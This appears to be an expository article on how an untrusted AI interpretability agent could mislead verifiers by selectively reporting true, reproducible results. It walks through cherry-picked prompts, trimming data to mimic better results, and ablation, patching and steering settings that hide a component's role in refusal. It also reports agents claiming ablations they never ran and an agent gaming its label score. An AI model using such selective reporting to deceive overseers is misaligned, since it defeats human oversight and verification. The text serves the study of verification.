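# Selective reporting of true results by an untrusted interpretability agent

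## What an interpretability agent reports and what reproducing it proves

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by studying its internal computations, not only its inputs and outputs. The work is slow. A researcher guesses what some part of the network does, tests the guess with an experiment, revises it and repeats. In the last few years, researchers have begun to give this work to language models that can write code and operate software. An *interpretability agent* is an AI system that designs, runs and writes up experiments on the internals of a neural network, called the *target model*.

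A person or another AI system, the *verifier*, then has to decide whether to believe the agent's report. The natural check is to rerun the reported experiments and compare the numbers. The report can still mislead even if every number matches, because the agent chose which experiments to run and which of them to report.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent, train and test fixes for ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, for up to 48 hours at a time. For seven of these kinds, 28 experienced researchers also offered ideas. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. In an interpretability study, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain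 ten components that the language model Llama-3-8B uses for mental arithmetic. The best version of the agent correctly explained eight of them and partly explained the other two.

### The basic experiments

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes in these layers are called activations. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each token separately. Most interpretability experiments alter one of these parts and observe the effect on the output.

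*Ablation* means removing or overwriting a component's output to see whether a behavior changes. For example, a researcher might set one attention head's output to zero and check whether GPT-2 Small still completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on a different input, to measure its causal effect. On the same sentence, a researcher could give the head the output it had on a sentence about two other people, and see how far the probability of "Mary" falls. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define the effect of a component on one prompt as a difference:

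effect = score on the normal run − score on the run with the component's activation replaced

The score can be any number that tracks the behavior, such as the probability of the right word. The same formula covers ablation, where the replacement value is zero or an average.

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output in a chosen way. In a standard example, researchers take the model's average activation on requests it refuses and subtract its average activation on requests it answers. Adding the difference to the activations while the model runs makes it refuse more.

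A *circuit* is a subset of components that, according to a researcher, carries out a particular task. One published circuit for the Mary sentence has 18 attention heads in six groups. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some suppress the repeated name, and some copy the remaining one to the end.

### From the experiments to the write-up

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain known circuits one component at a time. The agent starts with 20 prompts for the task and a first batch of measurements. It can see which tokens an attention head attends to, translate intermediate activations into the words they favor, patch activations, and look up token positions. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests the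 next experiments, often on prompts it wrote itself. A separate program runs them and returns the output. When the agent thinks it has the answer, it stops and writes a conclusion. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

Other systems vary the pattern. Before each test, HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, has to write a plan that states its prediction and the result that would refute it. It then writes and runs its own code. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the loop, but after three rounds without a supported hypothesis, HyVE keeps its latest guess as a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, the most important tool the company has found for agents that run experiments is access to Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that hold code and its output together. *Automated Interpretability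 and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent directs others that find and explain features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for a concept. The directing agent can change the number of prompts per concept, which is 500 by default.

The agent's final report is only a short summary of its work. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, it consists of a brief description of the component and a summary of the key evidence. For example, the agent wrote that one GPT-2 Small head identifies the person who receives something. As evidence, it reported that the head's attention weights on that person's name were typically 0.7 to 0.95, that ablating the head lowered the probability of the right word by 0.08 to 0.16, and that the head does not respond to companies. It did not say how many prompts any of these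 figures came from. A language model then grouped the components using such write-ups, without running new experiments, so results the agent had left out could not affect the grouping.

Human researchers also condense their results, and not always neutrally. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's open problems. They say papers often show results on carefully selected examples, and may leave out failures and any statistic on how many cases the explanation covers. An agent inherits this habit and produces much more output.

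### Why an agent might favor a conclusion

An agent is *untrusted* if the verifier cannot rule out that it has a motive to mislead. Such an agent may still be honest, and the checks should work whether or not it is.

An agent has the clearest motive to report selectively when it studies itself or a copy of itself. If the target model has a hidden goal, a copy of it plausibly has the same goal and the same reason to keep it out of the report. Barez and colleagues note that explainer models, which researchers train to describe another model's activations in words, usually start as copies of the target because copies tend to do the job better. They also warn that a model's account of itself cannot show that it isn't reasoning deceptively, and that such accounts are less reliable when the model has strong incentives to misreport. No experiment described so far caught an agent protecting a copy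 of itself, so the concern is based on its incentive to do so.

An agent can also favor some conclusions without any deceit, because its score rewards some experiments and not others. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that labels features and is scored on how well another model can predict, from the label alone, which texts activate the feature. In one run, it rephrased its label 45 times in a row, trying to improve its score by 2%, and investigated nothing further. It also had a steering tool for finding features that affect the model's output, but it rarely used the tool because steering results did not raise its score.

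An agent that already knows the accepted answer may also stop looking once it reaches that answer. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the published circuit for the Mary sentence from memory, including the heads and their roles. But the agent's accuracy collapsed when they scrambled its experimental results heavily enough, so memory alone does not explain its answers.

### What a rerun can settle

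A verifier can ask separately whether the experiments in a report happened as the agent stated, whether they reproduce, and whether they represent what a fair investigation would have found. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an automated checker built on a similar division, and tests it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans.

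Agents sometimes report experiments they never ran. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of MechEvalAgent's developers, describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed they had not. Agents also sometimes give explanations without running a causal experiment. Khan and colleagues had Claude Code, a general coding agent, work on 31 circuits without HyVE's fixed procedure. It intervened on the model in 15 cases, only observed it in 12, and in the other 4 inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Both problems are hard to detect by reading the report. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgments, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when Bai and colleagues removed its access to the code or its ability to run it.

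More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, largely because code did not run properly.

Representativeness is harder to define, since it depends on experiments that are missing from the report. A report is representative if its picture of the model lies within the range that fair investigations would produce. An investigation is fair if it chooses its prompts, components and measurements without regard to which conclusion they favor. Fair investigations can still disagree. The agent of Haklay and colleagues gave substantially different groupings from run to run on the same circuit, and defensible choices of method also change the numbers. The generalizability check in MechEvalAgent is similar, but it tests whether a finding carries over to a new model, new data or a related task. A representative report on one model can still fail that check on another.

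An *exact rerun* means running the reported code again on the reported inputs. If the numbers match, the verifier knows that the stated experiments give the stated results. This answers whether the experiments happened and whether they reproduce, though strictly it doesn't prove that the agent ran them before writing the report, which hardly matters once the results hold. A rerun can't show whether the results are representative, because the agent chose the inputs. It also repeats any mistake in the code. For example, Bai and colleagues describe validation code that checked whether an item was on a list instead of whether it was valid for the task, and an exact rerun would reproduce that code's results without revealing the mistake.

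Another of their cases is closer to selective reporting. An agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported that its circuit scored 0.66 on a measure of how well the circuit's outputs track the full model's. A replicating agent without access to the report got 0.72. The original agent had computed its score on only a subset of the examples. Since the replication scored higher, there is no reason to suspect that the original agent used the subset to improve its result. But a verifier who reran the same code on the same subset would presumably have got 0.66 again and had no reason to ask about the other examples.

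### The 200-prompt example

In this invented example, an agent wants to explain why a target model refuses harmful requests. It suspects one attention head and ablates it on 200 prompts that the model normally refuses. The refusal disappears on 60 prompts and remains on the other 140. The agent reports 20 of the 60, with the exact prompts and working code, and writes that ablating the head removed the refusal on every prompt shown. The verifier reruns all 20, sees the refusal disappear each time, and infers that this head is the model's general mechanism for refusing.

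Everything in the report is true, and the agent did not state the general claim; the reader inferred it. Barez and colleagues define behavioral coverage as the fraction of prompts on which intervening on the component has at least some minimum effect. This statistic shows where the inference goes wrong. Coverage is 30% (60/200) on the prompts the agent tested, but 100% (20/20) on the prompts it reported. Twenty prompts drawn at random from the 200 would almost never all have shown the effect, but the verifier does not know that there were 200. Rerunning the 20 reported prompts, even repeatedly or on another machine, gives 100% again.

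The head matters on 30% of the prompts, and a report that gave the full count would have supported that smaller claim. A developer who monitored the head to detect weakened refusals would be looking in the wrong place for 140 of the 200 prompts.

A label can also be broader than the behavior it describes when no agent has selected which results to report. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show that pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary text examples. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. They attribute the mismatch to the ambiguity of assigning one function to a component that performs it only some of the time, and do not suggest that anyone hid results.

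In *selective presentation*, the case in the example, the agent reports true results chosen for the conclusion they support and leaves out others that bear on it. In fabrication, the agent reports results from prompts it never ran, or alters the outcomes, and a rerun would have a good chance of exposing it. In honest error, the agent reaches a wrong conclusion without choosing results to support it, say because it tried only 20 prompts and they all happened to be of one kind. A verifier who has only the 20 prompts cannot tell this unlucky sample from selective presentation, since both reports would contain the same prompts and results.

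## Why selected true results mislead a reader

The verifier in the 200-prompt example reran twenty true results and still reached a false conclusion, by treating the twenty prompts as if the agent had drawn them at random. The strength of a result as evidence depends on how someone selected it to show, and probability theory gives the size of the difference.

### Twenty prompts drawn at random, and twenty chosen

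Suppose the verifier is weighing two claims about the attention head. One is that ablating it removes the refusal on 95% of prompts, and the other is that it does so on 30%. By Bayes' rule, reading a report multiplies the odds between the two claims by this ratio:

chance of this report if the 95% claim is true ÷ chance of this report if the 30% claim is true

If the agent drew twenty prompts at random and reported every result, the chance of twenty successes would be 0.95^20, or 36%, under the 95% claim and 0.30^20, or about 3 in 100 billion, under the 30% claim. The ratio is (0.95/0.30)^20, about ten billion to one. Even a verifier who initially thought the 30% claim a million times more likely would favor the 95% claim after seeing twenty successes.

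Now suppose the agent tested 200 prompts and reported only twenty of its successes. It would have about 190 successes to choose from if the 95% claim is true and about 60 if the 30% claim is true. Both are more than twenty, so the probability of this report is practically 1 under either claim. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the report should not change the verifier's odds.

Chosen successes still carry a little information. If the head mattered on only 5% of prompts, 200 tests would produce about ten successes, and the agent would have less than a 1% chance of finding twenty. So a verifier can rule out very rare effects, but only if they know the agent ran 200 tests. An agent that ran 2,000 could find twenty successes even if the head mattered on only 2% of prompts.

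A verifier usually can't be sure which procedure the agent followed. If the verifier thinks there is a one in ten chance that the agent selected its examples, whichever claim is true, the chance of the report is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36, or about 0.42, under the 95% claim. Under the 30% claim it is 0.1, because practically only a selecting agent could have produced the report. The ratio of the two chances drops from ten billion to about 4. If the chance of selection is one in a hundred, the ratio is about 36. Adding examples hardly helps, because the ratio can't exceed one divided by the chance of selection as long as a selecting agent could find enough successes to fill the report.

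### Running many tests and reporting the best

In the example the head did have a real effect, though a smaller one than the verifier inferred. Selection can also produce evidence for an effect that does not exist. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong with a probability of at most α, often 5%. An agent that runs N independent tests, none of them on a real effect, gets at least one significant result with probability

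1 − (1 − α)^N

If an agent runs 20 independent tests at α = 0.05 and none of the tested effects is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant. If the agent reports only a significant test, the verifier sees a result with a nominal 5% error rate, and an exact rerun reproduces it.

An interpretability agent can test many things, and GPT-2 Small alone has 144 attention heads. If none of them were related to a given behavior and the agent tested each one at the 5% level, it could expect about seven false positives and would almost certainly get at least one. At a stricter threshold of 0.5%, the chance of at least one would still be about 51%. These figures are rough because tests on heads of the same model are not independent. *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) makes the general point that someone with enough variables and cheap enough computing can find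 spurious correlations that meet any significance threshold.

Echenique and He separate two habits that lead to such findings. Some researchers show confirmation bias, discarding or playing down evidence against a hypothesis they already have, while others capitalize on chance by starting without a hypothesis and reporting whatever looks significant. The agent in the 200-prompt example showed confirmation bias, because it already suspected a particular head and kept the prompts that fit. An agent that scans all 144 heads and reports the one that stands out is capitalizing on chance, and it can mislead the verifier even if it has no preference about which head it names.

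Demanding more results can make the problem worse, as Komiyama and Maehara (2018) prove in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*. They consider a reporter who tests a new algorithm on many datasets and publishes some of the outcomes. If the reporter publishes only one, the formula above gives the chance of a false claim. Their second theorem shows that, with enough datasets, a reporter can publish the outcomes for nearly half of them and still claim a significant improvement for an algorithm that brings none.

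Publishing only the best half of a set of true results can make pure noise look significant. The best half of pure noise has an average well above zero, while the average needed for significance shrinks as the number of published results grows. Suppose the measured improvements scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A reporter who publishes the best 5 of 10 results needs an average of 0.74 and reaches it about half the time. One who publishes the best 50 of 100 needs only 0.23, and those 50 average about 0.8.

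Komiyama and Maehara also tested this on 66 real classification datasets, where gradient boosting beat logistic regression on average. A reporter who published only the results from the five datasets most favorable to logistic regression could claim the opposite with a p-value of about 0.0026. Comparing those five with five datasets drawn at random exposed the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

A verifier could instead correct for selection by treating the published results as the best of everything the reporter tried. This requires estimating how much the reporter tried, which Komiyama and Maehara say is generally hard to infer. It also penalizes honest reporters. The best third of pure noise averages about one standard deviation above the mean, so a reporter who published a random third of the results would need a true improvement of roughly that size to pass.

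### Assuming the worst about silence

Economists have studied readers who instead draw conclusions from what is missing. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a suspicious enough reader can force an interested party to disclose everything.

Take an agent that has run one broad test of its head. The result is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The agent wants the verifier to believe the number is high. It can show the result or stay silent, but it can't alter the result, because a rerun would expose that. The argument then goes as follows:

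1. Suppose the verifier treats silence as average and guesses 0.5. Any agent with a result above 0.5 does better by showing it.
2. Only agents with results below 0.5 now stay silent. A verifier who realizes this lowers the guess for silence to 0.25.
3. Agents with results between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by showing them, so the guess for silence falls to 0.125.
4. The same step repeats until the guess reaches 0, and only an agent with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from showing it.

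*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. This result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding.

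The same reasoning would give the correct estimate in the 200-prompt example if the verifier knew that the agent had run 200 tests. If the agent showed only 20 successes, the verifier would assume that the other 180 prompts had failed and estimate the effect at 10%. The agent could raise that estimate only by showing more successes, so it would show all 60. The verifier would then count the remaining 140 prompts as failures and correctly estimate the effect at 30%, without the agent having to show any failures.

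### When the reader does not know what exists

In practice, the verifier sees twenty prompts and doesn't know how many others there are. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the disclosure argument fails under this kind of uncertainty. If the reader is unsure whether the sender has any evidence, a sender with a bad result can stay silent and look like one with no result. An agent has trouble proving that it never ran a test, although it can easily show one it did run.

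The size of the effect is easy to work out for the broad test. Let q be the probability that the agent has run it. Suppose that an agent with a result shows it when it is at least t and hides it otherwise. After silence there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − q the agent has no result, and the verifier's best guess for the unknown value is ½. With probability q × t the agent is hiding a result, and hidden results average t/2. The verifier's estimate after silence is therefore

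[(1 − q) × ½ + q × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

An agent whose result is exactly t gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives q·t² + 2(1 − q)·t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Chance q that the agent has a result | Results it hides | Share of silent agents that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 29% |
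| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 90% |

As q approaches 1, t falls to 0 and full disclosure returns, but t falls slowly. When q is near 1, t is roughly √(1 − q), so the verifier has to cut the remaining doubt, 1 − q, to a quarter to halve the range of results that an agent can hide. A run log raises q for every test it records because it shows the verifier that a result exists.

The doubt also harms agents that are hiding nothing. At q = 0.9, if an agent never ran the test, the verifier's estimate is 0.24, when 0.5 would be right.

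### Choosing from many data points

Dye's sender has at most one piece of evidence, but an interpretability agent can have hundreds. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) extends the problem to senders with datasets so large that chance hardly affects their contents. Such a sender can delete observations until the rest look like the complete data of a better product, which can serve it better than showing only its successes.

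One of Gao's examples is an algorithm that predicts rain. A good version correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of cases, correctly predicts rain in 20%, gives a false alarm in 10% and misses rain in 10%. A bad version's figures, in the same order, are 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. The owner of a bad version who has 150 forecasts can expect 60 correct dry days, 30 correct rainy days, 45 false alarms and 15 misses. If the owner drops ten of the correct rainy days, 35 false alarms and five misses, the remaining 100 forecasts exactly match the proportions of a good version. The deception requires 1.5 times as much data as an honest owner of a good version would need for the same report.

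The agent in the 200-prompt example could do the same by reporting all 60 successes and only three of the 140 failures. The verifier would see 63 prompts with a 95% success rate, and the three admitted failures would make the report look candid. To imitate the 95% claim this way, the agent needs about 3.2 times as many prompts as it shows (0.95/0.30).

Gao concludes that an observer can't detect the deletions without some prior idea of how much data the sender ought to have. A verifier who knows that agents normally run about 200 prompts would ask why this report has 63. A vague prior helps senders with a lot of data and a bad product, and it hurts honest senders with little data, whose complete reports look like trimmed ones.

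Showing equal numbers of good and bad results doesn't solve the problem either. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which one observation in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one advocate presents 9s and an opponent presents the same number of 4s, a reader who averages them gets 6.5. Likewise, ten successes and ten failures from the 200 prompts would suggest that the head matters half the time.

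An agent can also keep running new experiments until it gets a result it wants to show. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs more and discloses only the outcomes it likes. If the reader knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by running that many, including uninformative ones if necessary, and disclosing every outcome. If the reader is sufficiently unsure of the maximum, suspicion of hidden outcomes can leave the sender worse off. This happens when the first experiment may leave the reader undecided, because the reader knows that the sender could then have run another and hidden a bad outcome.

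So an honest agent has its own reason to want a limit that the verifier can see. A fixed computing budget might provide a rough limit, but an agent can split the same budget into a few large experiments or many small ones.

How much selection damages a report depends on what share of its results the agent must show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models a sender who holds N pieces of evidence and can show K of them. It proves that for any fixed K, the reader eventually learns nothing as N grows. The paper also tests the model with urns. The sender wants the reader to believe that the urn is red. Balls marked A, the most favorable letter, make up 45% of a red urn and 10% of a yellow one.

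Suppose the urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and the sender shows the reader one of the balls it drew, choosing an A whenever it has one. If the sender drew only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.82. When the reader sees an A, that chance falls to 0.60 if the sender drew ten balls and to 0.50 if it drew fifty. A chance of 0.50 is the same as before the reader saw the ball, because fifty draws from a yellow urn almost always include an A too.

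But some selection can help the reader. If the sender must show three balls out of ten, it will have three As to show about 90% of the time with a red urn but only 7% of the time with a yellow one. In the model, a reader learns more from the best three of ten than from three balls the sender could not choose. With fifty draws, this advantage disappears because 89% of yellow urns also yield at least three As.

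### How much people discount selected evidence

In most of these models, the reader understands the sender's incentives and corrects for them, though the reader in Cao and Sun's example does not. Farina and colleagues tested how far 414 students at Columbia and New York University made this correction. Each student played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with the same N and K throughout. Senders saw the color of the urn and the letters on N balls, then showed up to K of the balls, where K was one or three. Receivers guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for high guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. After each round, everyone saw the urn's true color and all N balls.

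In the last 15 rounds, 56% of senders followed the fully selective strategy at least four times out of five. A minority were less selective. When senders showed three balls out of fifty, for example, 17% belonged to a group that showed its best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts and earned less than the selective senders. A verifier has no grounds to assume that an AI agent would be as reluctant to deceive.

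Receivers understood the problem but did not correct for it enough. When the sender had drawn one ball and showed them an A, they guessed 0.82 on average, which is the right answer for an unselected ball. When the sender had drawn fifty balls and showed them a single A, they guessed 0.64. The right guess against a fully selective sender is 0.50, though a somewhat higher guess was justified because some senders were not fully selective.

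It is fairer to compare the receivers' guesses with the best response to the senders the students actually faced. For single balls of equal quality, receivers lowered their guesses by 17 percentage points when the sender had fifty balls to choose from instead of one, but should have lowered them by 26. For sets of three balls, they lowered their guesses by 28 points when the number available rose from three to fifty, but should have lowered them by 43. In both cases they made about two-thirds of the necessary correction.

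They made errors of similar size when senders showed nothing, but senders with many balls almost never stayed silent, so selection caused more error overall. Selection also limits what a minimum disclosure rule can achieve. Farina and colleagues note that forcing senders to show exactly K results would change little when N is large, because they already show K. A verifier who requires twenty examples from an agent that has tested 200 prompts will get the twenty that the agent prefers.

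Other experiments found similar weaknesses. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, report that senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and that many receivers were not skeptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to grow more suspicious of a sender who disclosed only one, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

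The receivers were students guessing about urns and numbers, and a professional verifier or a language model might do better or worse. Their task was also easier than verifying an interpretability agent's report in two ways. First, Farina and colleagues told every receiver exactly how many balls the sender had, so that wrong beliefs about that number could not explain the mistakes. A verifier usually has to guess how many results the agent had. Second, the students saw the unshown balls after every round and could learn how much senders left out, whereas a verifier may never see the other 180 prompts.

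## Choices that change the result of ablation, patching and steering experiments

In the 200-prompt example, the agent ran one experiment many times and chose which outcomes to show. It could also have chosen how to run the experiment. An ablation needs a replacement for whatever it removes, a patch needs a second input, and steering needs a layer and a strength. Researchers have not agreed on settings for most of these choices, and they have published many cases where a defensible change gave a very different result. These weaknesses affect honest researchers too, but an agent that tries several settings and reports the one it likes can write a report that an exact rerun confirms in every detail.

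### What replaces the ablated part

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the rest still does the task. For the Mary sentence they compare logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for "Mary" that survives:

faithfulness = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit only) ÷ (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", full model)

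At 100%, the circuit alone prefers "Mary" as strongly as the full model does. Below 0%, it prefers "John".

The researchers who found this circuit reported a score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit using different ablation methods. The original method replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that mention three different people. Using the output from a single such sentence instead gave lower scores. So did ablating components at every token, whereas the original method left a component intact at the tokens where it belongs to the circuit. Ablating the connections between components, rather than the components themselves, gave much higher scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

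A circuit's score can depend on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's output favors "Mary" by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit's output favors "Mary" by 3 and by 2. Averaging these margins first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging per-prompt percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, so an agent could report almost any score by choosing a handful of prompts.

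The replacement value also helps determine which behavior the circuit explains. Setting an output to zero removes all the information it carries, while replacing it with an average removes only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the model, so by that test it belongs in the circuit. Swapping in the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't. Both results are correct for the method used. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared used seven different combinations of settings, so an agent could find a precedent for many of the choices it might want to make.

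Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. Some models have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites research in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would then seem to add only 0.3. Other heads lower the logit difference. A circuit that leaves out all of these heads and half of the helpful ones can still appear to recover the model's full performance, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem.

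### The inputs, direction and metric of a patch

Patching can only find components that handle a difference between the two inputs. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds components that process the landmark, but misses those that detect the language or predict a place name, because both sentences are in English and would normally continue with a place.

An agent could make an attention head appear to play no part in refusal by choosing which prompts to patch between. If it patches the head's output between two harmful requests on different topics, both of which the model refuses, the model will probably still refuse. The agent can then truthfully report that patching the head had no effect, even though patching between a harmful request and a harmless one might have shown an effect.

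The result of a patching experiment can also depend on the direction of the patch. A researcher can copy an activation from a normal run into an altered one to see whether this restores the behavior, or from an altered run into a normal one to see whether this breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two tests can give different results. Suppose a behavior needs both component A and component B. Restoring A alone in an altered run doesn't restore the behavior, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a normal run breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A restores the behavior and corrupting A has no effect. So an agent could correctly report that patching A had no effect, or that it had a decisive effect, by changing only the direction of the patch.

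The agent also has to choose a metric. Adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Accuracy ignores any change too small to alter the model's answer, so when several components contribute, the whole effect can seem to come from the one that happens to change the answer. Logit difference avoids both problems but can make damage look like a partial repair. If the altered run strongly favors the wrong word, a patch that only scrambles the model will weaken that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, but they recommend computing many. Each takes little extra computation once the model has run, so an agent has little excuse for reporting only one.

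### Patching a direction instead of a component

Researchers often look for a concept in one direction within a component's activation, meaning a weighted combination of the activation's numbers. Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along one or a few directions. Distributed alignment search finds such a direction by training it until patching along it changes the output in the way the researcher wants.

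Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even though the network does not use it. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first hidden value copies the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third does all the work. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally:

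1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Along the chosen direction, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the two runs sit at 1/√2 and 5/√2. The whole gap comes from h₁, since h₂ is 0 in both.
3. The patch closes the gap by moving the first run 4/√2 along the direction. This adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂, giving (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is now 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input had been 5, just as it would after a patch to h₃. The patch gets its information from h₁ and affects the output through h₂, though the two are not connected when the network runs normally.

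Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They trained one direction in the MLP block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every head and MLP block adds its output. Earlier research on the Mary sentence had found no significant contribution from that MLP block. The figures below give the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

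| What the patch replaces | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction keeps its effect under both controls, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect under one and all of it under the other. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers. An agent that reported the 46.7% without the other two rows would be reporting a real, reproducible effect.

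Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. The group includes developers of distributed alignment search, and they regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information. They argue, among other things, that the test also rejects good directions. In the small network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Yet when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the h₃ direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch moved the output from 1 to only 1.8. The figure is this low because they did not rescale the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, the output reaches 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

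The two groups also disagree about the metric. The patch that cut the model's preference by 46.7% changed its actual answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues see 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components together determine the answer, and that patching three with this much influence would reliably change it. An agent could report either number, since both come from the same patches.

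The groups agree on the facts more than their language suggests. Wu and colleagues also found that patching the MLP block almost never changed the answer, while patching a direction in the residual stream changed it in about 70% of cases. This shows that the direction can be used to control the output. An agent needs more evidence, such as the controls in the table, to claim that the model itself uses that direction.

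In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a patch to make Pythia-1B use singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones. The model does not follow this rule on its own, but it represents gender and can make verbs plural, and the patch linked the two. They also studied Llama 3.1 8B, which an interpretability benchmark had suggested might store whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. They found a two-dimensional subspace that let them change the tens digit as if they had changed the carry. Ablating this subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need it, although they note that backup components could hide a larger effect. The same method could also link the carry to adding numbers other than 10.

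These results depended on how flexible a transformation the search could use. The usual kind, which only rotates the activation space, could not align either rule consistently, but allowing some stretching in two dimensions was enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with no limit on complexity, a transformation matching a network to an algorithm always exists. In its experiments, complex transformations matched algorithms even to networks that could not do the task.

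### The layer, strength, prompts and side effects of steering

In steering experiments, the agent also chooses the layer where it adds the vector and the vector's strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on 15 metrics in two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally produced more of the target behavior and more side effects. An agent can therefore report only the strength that suits its conclusion.

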